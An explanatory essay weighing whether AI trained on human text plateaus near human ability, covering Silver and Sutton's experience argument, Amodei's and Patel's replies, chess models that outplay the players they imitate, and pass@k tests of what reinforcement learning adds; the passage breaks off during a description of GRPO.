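# Testing whether learning from human text has a ceiling: predictions and evidence, 2024 to 2026

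## The two views and what each predicts

Large language models are neural networks that developers train on enormous collections of text, most of it written by people. Researchers disagree about how capable this training can make them. On the imitation-ceiling view, a system that learns by imitating human text will level off near the ability of the people who wrote it, and systems that learn from their own trial and error will overtake it. On the pretraining-as-general-method view, predicting text at scale is a general way to turn computing power ("compute") into ability, and it continues to produce gains, either alone or as the base for later training.

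### How the systems learn

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Pretraining sets these weights by training the network to predict the next token in a text, over trillions of examples. The developer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a passage up to some point, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to that token. The penalty is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. The network produced by pretraining is called the base model.

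A network gets the lowest possible average penalty when its probabilities match the real frequencies in human writing. If three in ten writers make a certain mistake in a certain kind of passage, the ideal predictor gives that mistake a probability of 0.3. Being right where people are wrong does not lower its penalty, and this is most of the intuition behind the idea of a ceiling.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system acts, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned the reward. In one round of training, a language model might write sixteen attempts at a problem. A grader scores each attempt, and the training program raises the probability of the choices that led to high scores and lowers the rest. Nobody has to show the model a correct solution. But if all sixteen attempts fail, they all get the same score and there is nothing to reinforce. A model with a one-in-a-million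 chance of success would need about a million attempts to earn its first reward. RL therefore depends heavily on the model it starts from, and much of the dispute is about that starting point.

The score can come from a verifier, an automatic procedure that checks whether an output is right. Examples include a set of program tests and a proof checker, which confirms that each line of a formal proof follows from the lines before it. Where no verifier exists, developers usually rely on people instead. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, explained the standard method in a March 2023 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. Human feedback is used to train a reward function, which then scores the model's attempts automatically. Nearly all the work is automated, but the model is still trained towards what the human raters liked.

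### The imitation-ceiling view

David Silver played a central part in AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing programs. Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton grant that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities to a competent level. They claim that imitation "in isolation" has not reached superhuman intelligence across many important topics and tasks, and likely cannot. This does not rule out reaching it through imitation followed by something else, and "likely" and "many" allow for exceptions.

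Silver and Sutton give three reasons to expect a ceiling on learning from human text. Developers have already used most of the text that could still improve a strong system, or soon will. A fixed recipe for producing synthetic text helps only until an improving system outgrows it. New theorems, technologies and scientific discoveries are by definition missing from existing text. Silver and Sutton illustrate the third reason with a thought experiment. A system trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem through spirits, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago through Newtonian mechanics. People got past each stage by running experiments and changing their minds, which a system confined to the writing of its day cannot do.

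Another of their arguments, about rewards, would hold even if the supply of text were endless. Silver and Sutton use the term human prejudgement for an expert's rating of a system's proposed action before its consequences are known. They say it usually leads to an "impenetrable ceiling", because the system cannot discover a strategy that the rater fails to appreciate. They want grounded rewards instead, which are signals that come from the consequences of the action. In their example, an expert's opinion of a cake recipe is prejudgement, while an eater's report of how the cake tasted is a grounded reward. Both judgements come from people, so the distinction is whether the judgement comes before or after the consequences.

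Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents that learned from experience mastered board games, video games and other simulated tasks with a precisely defined reward, but did not make the jump from simulation to open-ended reality. Human data supplied the breadth that those agents lacked. Silver and Sutton expect the next generation of agents to combine that breadth with learning from experience, and they think the change may already have started with language models. Their leading example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, which began with about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. Because AlphaProof learned from both human proofs and its own, a defender of pretraining could cite it equally well.

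Sutton takes a harder line when he speaks for himself. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), he argued that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen in the world. He said that pretraining gives the model no goal, and that without one there is no right thing to say and no standard of truth for its supposed knowledge. Patel proposed a compromise in which a pretrained model goes on to learn from experience. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle but always has been in practice, because researchers get locked into it and are then beaten by methods that scale better. He said his psychological explanation of the lock-in was speculation. This is his reading of his own 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", in which he argued from the history of the field that general methods that exploit growing compute win over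 methods that build in human knowledge. He made an exception for mathematics, which he regards as closer to planning than to learning about the world.

So Silver and Sutton's joint paper leaves pretraining a role as a first stage, while Sutton, speaking for himself, thinks it is the wrong place to start. Each has since founded a company. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports a $5 billion valuation for Silver's company, which seeks superintelligence with the methods behind the game-playing programs. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and his former student present Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They call synthetic data "a big mistake". Sutton puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, which is low, but well above what the phrase "dead end" in the title of his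 interview with Patel suggests.

### The pretraining-as-general-method view

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, rejects the distinction on which the other camp bases its view. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei* (February 2026), he described the "Big Blob of Compute", a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017 and still holds. He says that clever new techniques matter little compared with the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and enough numerical stability for training to run smoothly. Next-token prediction is one such objective, and reaching a goal through reinforcement learning (RL) is another. Amodei said that pretraining was still giving gains and that RL had begun to show the same pattern, with performance rising linearly with the logarithm of training time over a wide variety of tasks.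 He offered no data to support this, and his company sells the systems in question, so the claim deserves to be checked against outside measurements.

Amodei expects breadth because of how earlier language models developed. GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model trained on a narrow body of fiction, did not generalize well to other kinds of text, but GPT-2, trained on a broad scrape of the internet, did. He recalls giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, in effect performing a crude linear regression that nobody had taught it. He expects RL to generalize in the same way as developers move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. He leaves open why models need trillions of tokens and people do not, but guesses that this does not matter because pretraining sits somewhere between human evolution and human learning. He thinks,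 but does not claim to know, that pretraining and RL, together with what a model can learn from the text in front of it, may be enough for systems that match the best human minds.

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025), Patel makes a narrower claim, that human text supplies the starting point RL needs. Language models have won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and written whole applications after RL against real tests of correctness, and he thinks no one could have trained a system to do so from scratch. This is plausible because a network with random weights would produce gibberish every time and never earn a reward. He borrows Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuel, which will run out but which industrial society needed to get from water wheels to solar panels. Patel also holds that imitation and RL are points on one scale, since next-token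 prediction amounts to RL with one-token episodes.

Patel concedes that someone will probably find a general method that learns from scratch, and that it will probably outperform the best systems trained until then. If language models reach human-level generality first, he expects the successors they build to follow Sutton's vision. Patel and Sutton therefore largely agree about the long run, but they disagree about which kind of system will reach human-level generality first and whether starting from human data helps or hinders.

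The most direct argument against any ceiling came from Sutskever in the 2023 interview. Patel suggested that next-token prediction might match human performance but never surpass it. Sutskever answered that one could ask a good enough network what a person of great insight and ability would do. No such person may exist, but the network might extrapolate, because predicting text well means modelling whatever produced it, including the writers' thoughts and habits. He said the insight would come from the data of regular people, and that this should work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". He offered no experiment, and it is hard to tell in advance how far "pretty decent" reaches. He was later more reserved about scale. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expects another age of research from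 2026 on.

Researchers at the same company can hold different views. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that some of Silver's former colleagues still believe language models can go a long way, as do many people at Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Strong and weak versions

Each view comes in a strong and a weak form, and a good deal of the public argument mixes them up.

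The strong form of the imitation-ceiling view is that a system trained only to imitate cannot exceed the best of its human sources (an in-principle ceiling). The weak form is that such a system can exceed its sources, but further gains from human data become too small or take too many resources compared with gains from experience (a practical ceiling). A single clean counterexample is enough to refute the in-principle ceiling, but refuting the practical ceiling requires comparing the resources needed to learn from human data and from experience, and such comparisons are much harder to obtain.

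The strong form of the other view is that pretraining alone is enough, so larger models and more text would take a system well past human experts with little else. The weak form is that RL may supply much of the later gain, but it works because of what the base model already learned in pretraining.

Hardly anyone quoted above holds a strong form of either view outright. Silver and Sutton mostly argue for a practical ceiling, though they imply one in principle when they write that agents under human-centred RL "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". Amodei and Patel both defend the foundation version. Sutskever came closest to "alone suffices" in 2023, but even he expected the technology to include other ideas eventually. The weak versions are compatible, because a person can believe both that more text now adds little and that RL would make no progress without the text already used.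 People still disagree about whether the human starting point becomes a handicap, whether gains spread from tasks with a verifier to tasks without one, and how soon experience becomes the cheaper source of ability.

Models must also be compared with human sources on each task separately. Amodei remarks that a pretrained model knows more than he does about samurai, baseball and low-pass filters. No person has that breadth, so if breadth counted as exceeding the best human source, models would have passed the in-principle ceiling years ago, and we would have learned little from it.

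### Three grades of feedback

The two views differ most on tasks where right answers are hard to establish. Silver and Sutton distinguish grounded rewards from prejudgement, and Amodei distinguishes objective rewards from subjective ones. Dividing tasks into three grades helps sort the evidence.

- **Automatic check.** A program can tell at once, and cheaply, whether the output is right. Formal proofs and code with good tests belong here. A system can practise millions of times.
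- **Truth that arrives later.** The world gives a definite answer after a delay, as with forecasts and drug trials. Practice is possible but slow. Silver and Sutton themselves note that physical trials take time and may act as a brake on progress.
- **Human judgement only.** No later event settles the matter, and people's opinions are the only standard. The literary quality of a novel is a clear case.

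Amodei's examples of tasks that are hard to verify fall into two of these grades. He names planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery on the scale of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and writing a novel. The mission will eventually succeed or fail, though such results come far too late and too rarely to train on, while a novel never has a true answer. He told Patel that these tasks are his one small remaining doubt, even over a decade, but that he is almost certain there is a path because he already sees substantial generalisation from verifiable tasks to others.

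Some tasks allow both kinds of reward. A speech meant to change votes can be scored by counting the votes, which Silver and Sutton would accept as a grounded reward, or by an expert's mark, which is prejudgement. Performance is also hard to measure on tasks that only people judge. If raters cannot recognise a strategy better than their own, they cannot reward it in training or credit it in an evaluation. A lack of superhuman results on such tasks is therefore weaker evidence of a ceiling than it looks.

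### Four predictions

The versions differ on four points. Several of the expectations below follow from their proponents' verbal arguments, though no proponent has stated them in quite this form.

| Point at issue | In-principle ceiling | Practical ceiling | Pretraining is the foundation | Pretraining alone suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling off near expert level | A purely imitative system stops at its best human source, however much compute it gets | Imitation passes experts on some tasks, then gains per unit of cost fall away | Gains from text may slow, but pretraining plus RL shows no bend at expert level | No bend at expert level while compute and data keep growing |
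| Source of capability gains | Everything beyond the best human comes from experience | A growing share comes from experience, including abilities absent from the base model | Both stages contribute, and RL achieves more on a stronger base model | Mostly larger pretraining; RL brings out what is already there |
| Superhuman results where nothing checks the answer | None | Rare and small until grounded rewards exist | Yes, spreading from checked tasks, with a lag | Yes, at roughly the pace of checked tasks |
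| Systems built mainly on experience | The only route past the experts | They overtake as compute grows | Narrow or late for now; they may win in the end | They stay behind outside closed games |

The row on sources of gains is needed to interpret the others, because both views can explain the same result. Suppose a model is trained with RL on mathematics and code and afterwards writes better legal briefs than any lawyer. Amodei would call that generalisation within a single method. Silver and Sutton could answer that the improvement came from experience in mathematics and code and carried over to law. The briefs alone would not decide between them; someone would also have to show how good the model was before RL. Gains from RL are also hard to credit to experience alone. In his generous restatement of Sutton's case, Patel points out that people design the environments in which language models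 now do their RL, choosing the skills and building the tests. On that reading, today's RL is itself partly a way of putting human knowledge into the model.

### What would count as a plateau

"Levelling off" must be defined strictly enough that the prediction could prove false. A plateau supports the imitation-ceiling view only if it occurs at expert level, on a scale that extends well beyond that level, while the system's training inputs keep growing.

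On an exam with a maximum of 100 points, every improving system's scores flatten out near 100 because no more points are available. If experts also score about 95, the scores will seem to flatten at human level, but that isn't evidence about imitation. The same problem affects any test that counts agreement with an expert's answers as correct, since no system can outscore the expert even if it is right more often. Chess ratings are a better measure because the scale extends far above the best human player, so flattening near that player's rating would be evidence about imitation.

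The level at which the curve flattens also matters. If it flattens far below expert performance, that suggests some other shortage, perhaps of data on the subject. If it flattens far above expert performance, that is evidence against the in-principle ceiling, though there could still be a practical ceiling at that level. Inputs also have to keep growing, because otherwise the curve may flatten only because spending stopped.

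If each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, progress will feel slower and cost more each time, but it will still follow a straight line on the logarithmic scale that Amodei describes. These diminishing returns are not a bend, which is a change in the line's slope. In an invented example, a system gains 200 points per tenfold increase until it reaches 2,800, the level of the best people, and then gains only 20 per tenfold increase, although the scale runs to 4,000. That would be the kind of plateau a ceiling predicts. The practical ceiling is a claim about relative cost, so it also requires that the same money would buy more improvement if spent on experience.

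### How much an observation can settle

Both camps can point to plenty of things that went as they expected. The useful measure is how much more strongly one view expected the result than the other did. If *A* and *B* are the two views and *E* is an observation, then by Bayes' rule

P(*A* | *E*) / P(*B* | *E*) = [P(*A*) / P(*B*)] × [P(*E* | *A*) / P(*E* | *B*)].

The odds between the two views after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the observation's probabilities under each view. An observation is discriminating if that ratio is far from 1.

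The growing share of compute that developers spend on RL is only weak evidence for the imitation-ceiling view, because both sides expected it. Holders of that view predicted that experience would become the main source of improvement, and Patel granted in the interview with Sutton that the defenders of language models also expect the overwhelming share of future compute to go to learning from experience. If a rising RL share had a probability of 0.9 under the imitation-ceiling view and 0.8 under the pretraining view, seeing it rise would multiply the odds in favour of the imitation-ceiling view by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, which would move someone who started at 50 per cent to 53. Shifting the odds tenfold would take about twenty independent observations of that strength, and successive reports of one trend are far from independent.

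The weak versions differ on how likely a system is to produce clearly superhuman work on a task that only human judgement can assess, if it never received grounded rewards for that task. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of this happening within some fixed period is 0.15 under the practical ceiling and 0.6 under the foundation version. If it happens, the odds move by a factor of 4 towards the foundation version, and an observer who gave that version a 50 per cent chance should now give it 80. If the period passes without it, the odds move by a factor of 0.85/0.4, or about 2, towards the practical ceiling. One observation of this kind is stronger evidence than a long run of news about RL budgets.

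How strongly a result favors one view over the other depends on which versions of the two views are compared. If a network trained only on human examples outperformed every person it had imitated, that would nearly rule out an in-principle ceiling on that task. It would barely change the odds between the view that the ceiling is practical and the view that pretraining is the foundation, because people who hold either view already accept that this could happen.

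## Chess models trained only on human games

Chess is a good place to look for a counterexample to the in-principle ceiling, because researchers can choose whose games a network learns from and measure whether it outplays those players. The test requires models that learned only by predicting human moves. That excludes AlphaZero, which learned by playing itself, and the chess models in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which underwent RL after pretraining.

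### Chess ratings

A chess rating is a number that predicts results. In the Elo system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. An advantage of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, 200 points gives 0.76 and 400 points gives 0.91. Researchers run the formula backwards to rate a program from its results against an opponent of known strength. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, put the human range at roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest.

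Ratings based on a few hundred games are imprecise. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026), a technical report on a chess network, gives margins of error of about ±70 points after 100 games and ±30 after 1,000. Ratings from different groups of players or different speeds of play are also not exactly comparable.

### The experiment with capped ratings

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) drew on about a billion human games played in 2023 on Lichess, a free chess server. They trained separate networks, called ChessFormers, on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500. They use "transcendence" to mean that a model outperforms everyone whose data it learned from. (Monroe and colleagues' Chessformer is an unrelated design.)

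Each ChessFormer had 50 million weights and learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". It received no board, rules or player ratings, so it had to infer the position of the pieces from the text alone. During testing it could output any string of characters, and it lost the game if five attempts produced no legal move.

Zhang and colleagues measured each model's strength by having it play 100 games against each of three weakened levels of Stockfish, a chess program that at full strength plays far better than any person. They had first rated those levels on Lichess at 1552, 1842 and 2142, give or take about 50 points, through several hundred games against other bots.

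The model trained on players up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1450 to 1500, and the model trained on players up to 1300 reached about 1500. The model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass its cap. A player rated 1450 should score about 93 per cent against one rated 1000, so the first gap is far too large to be measurement error, even if a few players under the cap were better than their ratings. The second gap is about 200 points. Errors in rating Stockfish account for part of it, but Zhang and colleagues report it as significant.

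Both successes depended on how the program used the network's probabilities to choose a move. When it chose at random in proportion to those probabilities, no model exceeded its cap.

### Why a copy can beat the players it copies

A setting called the temperature, written τ, controls that choice. At τ = 1, the program draws each move with the probability the network gave it. At lower temperatures, it favours the likelier moves more strongly. In the usual implementation, it raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so they add up to one. Near τ = 0, it almost always plays the most likely move.

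Suppose 100 players face the same position. Forty find the best move, and ten make each of six different errors. A network that has learned these players perfectly gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each error 0.1. Sampling at temperature τ = 1 therefore produces the best move 40 per cent of the time. At τ = 0.5 it does so 73 per cent of the time, and the rate approaches 100 per cent as τ approaches zero. Lowering τ increasingly favours the most common move, which here is the best one even though most of the players missed it.

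Now suppose that 55 of the 100 players make the same tempting error, 40 find the best move and the other five each play a different move. Sampling at τ = 1 picks the best move 40 per cent of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts this to 35 per cent, and always taking the most common move cuts it to zero. Favouring common moves therefore cancels errors that differ from player to player but reinforces an error that most players share.

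Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. They imagine *k* experts, where expert *i* gives answer *y* to input *x* with probability *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*), and a network with unlimited data that learns their average exactly:

*f̄*(*y*|*x*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*).

At τ = 1 the network's expected reward is the average of the experts' rewards, so faithful imitation never beats the best expert in this setting. This theorem is a formal statement of the in-principle ceiling. The second result is that a sufficiently low temperature beats the best expert if and only if always giving the most probable answer does. Zhang and colleagues show that this condition holds for a single expert who is correct except for mistakes made uniformly at random. It also holds for several experts who are each right in their own area and guess at random elsewhere, as long as the test covers at least two of the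 areas.

Beating the best player is harder than beating a typical one. In a single position, the vote can only tie with a player who finds the best move, so it can beat her only over many positions. Suppose the most common choice among 100 players is the right move in 85 per cent of positions. The vote then makes fewer mistakes than the best player if she finds the right move in 70 per cent of positions, but more if she finds it in 90 per cent. The vote can therefore beat the best player most easily in a group where nobody is much stronger than the others, and a cap on ratings creates such a group.

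The proofs assume that all the experts face the same inputs and contribute equally, and that the test inputs resemble the training inputs. Real chess does not meet these assumptions, because after about the fifteenth move almost every game reaches a position that nobody in the data has faced, so there are no human moves to count as votes. The network has to treat similar positions alike. Zhang and colleagues support this with a map of the network's internal representations, in which positions with similar prospects lie near each other. The map is suggestive, but the models' ratings are better evidence.

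Lowering the temperature τ from 1 to near zero raised the model's chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by an average of only about two percentage points per position. The gain was concentrated in a small share of positions, where it could exceed five points, as one would expect if the vote mainly prevents occasional blunders. The model also played Stockfish's preferred move 29.6 per cent of the time, up from 22.6.

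### Learning from stronger players

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at the 1500 cap to a lack of diversity. In positions common enough to compare, moves varied most among players rated up to 1000 and least among players rated up to 1500. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same relation does not hold between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. The measurement fits this theory but is a weak test of it, because it covers three overlapping sets of players and mostly openings and endgames. Better players may also agree more because more of them choose the right move, and the amount of disagreement does not show whether they make the same errors.

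There is other evidence that people share many errors. Maia is an earlier family of networks, each trained on games by Lichess players in one narrow rating band. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that when a player makes a terrible blunder, Maia predicts that exact blunder more than a quarter of the time. In one example, the models predict that players keep choosing a tempting but wrong pawn move until they reach a rating of around 1500, so a vote among players below that level would choose it too. Research on group judgement also supports the condition about errors. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) cites a finding that human groups are more accurate when their members' judgements are less correlated, even after controlling for each member's accuracy.

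Nobody appears to have repeated the capped-rating experiment, but Maia shows a similar pattern. Anderson and colleagues say each Maia plays above the band it learned from, and they compare the weakest one to a committee of 1100-rated players. Its measured advantage depends on the speed of play. Lichess listed the bot at 1582 in slow games, and a later Lichess page listed it at 1459 in fast ones, both well above 1100.

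Models lose their advantage over the players they learn from as those players get stronger. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Maia model trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 falls hundreds of points short of them even at low temperature, except in the very fastest games, where people have little time to calculate. The paper describes the same shortfall in Go, where networks trained on top-expert and master-level games had not got past the middle of the expert range. Badanin's results fit this pattern. His network scored 1837 after learning from players rated 1800 and above, and 1890 after further training on players rated 2200 and above. These scores come from games against Stockfish, so they can't be compared directly with the players' Lichess ratings, but raising the minimum player rating by 400 points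 added only about 50 points to the network's score.

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) ran the best test against people in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*. They trained a network called Allie on 91 million human games, with the players' ratings as part of the input, and several versions of it then played 7,483 games on Lichess. One version was set to play like someone rated 2500, a level that only about 0.4 per cent of Lichess players reach, and always played the most likely move. Although the training data included play at that level, this version performed at 2260 against opponents rated around 2500, and it lost three quarters of its games against players above 2400. This is a small, direct trial of Sutskever's suggestion that one could ask a network what a person of great ability would do.

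Allie reached 2528 against the same class of opponent once it could search, trying out possible continuations before choosing a move. It had learned from human games both which moves to consider and how to judge the resulting positions. Searching requires no further training, but it requires exact rules for simulating the game, so this result is weaker evidence about areas without such rules, such as legal advice.

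These models probably fall short of strong players partly because strong players look ahead, while a network that picks its move in a single pass has to reproduce the result of that calculation without doing it. Another likely reason is that a model's own small mistakes lead to positions that the players it imitates would have avoided, so it has fewer relevant examples to learn from. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes this problem in networks that imitate a searching program, and addresses it by training the network on its own games.

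Network size alone does not explain the shortfall. Badanin cites an earlier model by Ruoss and colleagues that reached 2895 on Lichess without searching, with 270 million weights to Allie's 355 million. It learned from Stockfish's evaluations of moves, not from human play. A network of this kind can therefore represent much stronger chess than Allie learned from people. This fits a practical ceiling better than it fits the claim that more human data is enough. However, Stockfish is a search program, not a system that learned by experience, and the comparison leaves out the computation needed to produce its evaluations. Allie's developers also found that the supply of human games limited their model more than its size did.

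### Three ways past the sources

Voting is one way for a model to outperform the people it imitates. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. The researchers tested them using an invented world of about 25,000 people, places and other entities, linked by 54,500 facts that could not have been in any model's pretraining data. Simulated experts, each knowing part of this world, wrote short paragraphs about it. The researchers then trained language models on the paragraphs and asked them to complete facts.

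**Skill denoising** works like a majority vote among experts. Each expert knew a fixed share of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest, with errors drawn independently. With 100 experts who each knew only 20 per cent of the facts, the model answered more than 80 per cent correctly when it gave its most probable answer. At τ = 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20 per cent. The improvement depended on the experts making different errors, which the experiment ensured by design. Real experts may share errors because they read the same textbooks.

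**Skill selection** works when experts write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90 per cent of legal questions and 10 per cent of questions about codes and ciphers, and a cryptographer is the reverse. Each averages 50 per cent over the two subjects. If each writes nine tenths of the text on their own subject, a model that copies the mixture is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of the time on both, without any lowering of the temperature. If both write equally about everything, the model gets 50 per cent and gains nothing. For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues prove that this kind of gain requires

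E[(*r*ₐ(*x*) − *r*_b(*x*)) (*g*(*a*|*x*) − *g*(*b*|*x*))] > 0,

where *r* is how well an expert does on input *x* and *g* is the probability that a text about *x* came from that expert. On average, the better expert on a question must also be the one who writes about it more.

The experiment divided the facts into 5,000 areas and varied how closely the experts stuck to their own. Even when each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts, models trained on enough different experts came close to perfect accuracy, and accuracy rose the more the experts kept to their areas. The chess results do not show whether something similar happens with real people, but *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) offers a modest hint. In chess endgames, an imitation method that estimates each player's skill lost 3.27 pawns' worth of advantage per move, compared with 4.00 for plain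 imitation, though both played badly.

**Skill generalization** is meant to let a model answer questions that no single expert could. For example, one expert might know who wrote a film and another might know which prize that writer won, but neither could say which prize the film's writer won. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on single facts and on combined facts where one expert knew both halves, then tested it on combinations where different experts knew each half. When trained on 80,000 combined examples, the model answered 34 per cent of the questions correctly, against 20 per cent for a method that guessed from how often names and relations occur together. Adding varied phrasings of the single facts raised this to 37 per cent. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of combined examples, so the useful kind of diversity was in the combinations in the training data.

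Letting the model write down the intermediate step, the writer's name, raised accuracy to over 60 per cent. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the task into skill selection, since each step is known to at least one expert.

They attribute generalization to networks' tendency to learn simple solutions. Memorizing *D* combined examples takes *D* stored entries, while storing the single facts and a rule for joining them takes one entry per fact plus some overhead, so the rule is simpler once *D* exceeds that total. In the experiment, memorizing would take 80,000 entries and the rule 54,500 plus overhead, so the model should have learned the rule unless the overhead was very large. It still failed on about two thirds of the questions, so the tendency towards simplicity in real networks seems much weaker than the argument assumes.

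### Exceeding the sources and finding what none of them knew

The three routes let a model exceed its sources in different senses and to different degrees. With skill selection, a model beats every individual source on a broad test, but it may not beat the best source on any one subject. In the example above, the model scores 82 per cent on law and the lawyer scores 90. Chatbots commonly show this kind of breadth, which is not evidence against a ceiling on each individual task.

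Denoising can beat the best source on a single task, and the ChessFormers trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 did so, which makes the in-principle ceiling false for those players. A defender of the ceiling could fairly say that the true source is the whole crowd, whose opinion the model only reports, but would then have to give up the claim that an imitator cannot outperform the best person it imitates. Whether denoising can also surpass the world's best players is untested. No experiment here trained a model on their games and got something stronger than all of them without search, and the results for Maia, Go and Allie suggest that this would be difficult.

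Denoising also has a limit, however strong the sources are, because in the theory the winning answer is always one that some of the experts already gave. A ChessFormer may play a whole game that no 1000-rated player could have played, through positions nobody has seen before, but it does so by avoiding errors. Zhang and colleagues write that their results offer no evidence of a model producing solutions that a human expert could not devise.

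Generalization goes the furthest of the three, because no single expert could have given the answers. But the answers follow from facts the experts held between them, so anyone who had read both could have worked them out. This could still matter a great deal in practice, since a large scientific literature probably supports many conclusions that nobody has drawn. A discovery that requires a new observation is different. Silver and Sutton's ancient system, trained on writing that explained the world through spirits, could have combined everything its sources believed and still lacked the experiments that proved them wrong. Abreu and colleagues call this case skill discovery and say their framework does not cover it.

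## Repeated-sampling tests of what reinforcement learning adds

The chess models that outplayed their human sources did so because a program favoured the moves the network already gave the highest probability. Reinforcement learning (RL) may do something similar for language models. A base model might already produce the right solution occasionally, and RL might only make it do so more often, which researchers call sharpening. The alternative is discovery, in which RL teaches the model solutions it could not produce before. Both raise ordinary test scores, so distinguishing them requires a different measurement.

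### Giving a model many attempts

The usual method is to let a model try each problem many times and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled attempts is correct. For a single problem on which each attempt succeeds with probability *p*,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a base model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, its pass@1 on that problem is 1 per cent and its pass@256 is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92 per cent. The model would appear unable to solve the problem on an ordinary test, although it can nearly always solve it given enough tries.

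Nobody knows *p* in advance. Researchers therefore draw *n* attempts, count the correct ones, *c*, and calculate

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the probability that *k* attempts picked at random from the *n* are all wrong. Suppose a model makes four attempts, one of them correct, and *k* is 2. Three of the six possible pairs leave out the correct attempt, so the estimate is 0.5. Putting *c*/*n* into the first formula would give 0.44, and that shortcut is too low on average. Researchers then average the estimates over all the problems in a test.

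When *k* equals *n*, the estimate for a problem is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 if none did. Published pass@k curves often end at this point, where chance affects the estimate most. If a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average, a run of 256 attempts will include a success only about 63 per cent of the time.

A language model assigns some tiny probability to every possible text, so with unlimited attempts it would solve any problem that has a written answer. Calling a solution "absent from the base model" can therefore only mean that it was too rare to appear in the number of attempts made.

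### Base models catch up

The most cited result comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RL with a verifier. For mathematics, they mainly used base models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 with 8 billion. For code and questions about images, they started from models that already had some training after pretraining. The largest *k* was 128 on some tests and 1,024 on others.

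At *k* = 1, the RL-trained models clearly outperformed the base models. As *k* rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on the mathematics benchmarks. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-weight base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its RL-trained version at *k* = 128. The curves for code and images followed the same pattern.

An invented example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves one problem on 20 per cent of attempts and a second on 2 per cent, while its RL-trained version solves the first on 90 per cent and never solves the second. With one attempt at each problem, the RL-trained version has the higher average success rate, 45 per cent to 11. With 256 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the RL-trained version still solves only the first.

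Yue and colleagues used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 on 2,000 olympiad-level problems, then tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1 on new problems (%) | pass@256 on new problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the gain at one attempt came in the first 150 steps, when the score at 256 attempts fell by less than a point. The six RL algorithms compared scored between 67.0 and 69.7 per cent at 256 attempts, roughly matching the base model, and three of them finished slightly above it. The range of problems the model could solve narrowed clearly only later in training. By then, at 128 problems per step, training had gone through the 2,000 problems about 29 times, and pass@1 had reached 42.5 per cent on those problems, compared with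 28.3 per cent on new ones. Some of the narrowing may therefore be a result of training too long on a small set of problems.

The arithmetic of GRPO suggests why rare solutions fail to spread. The algorithm gives attempt *i* the score

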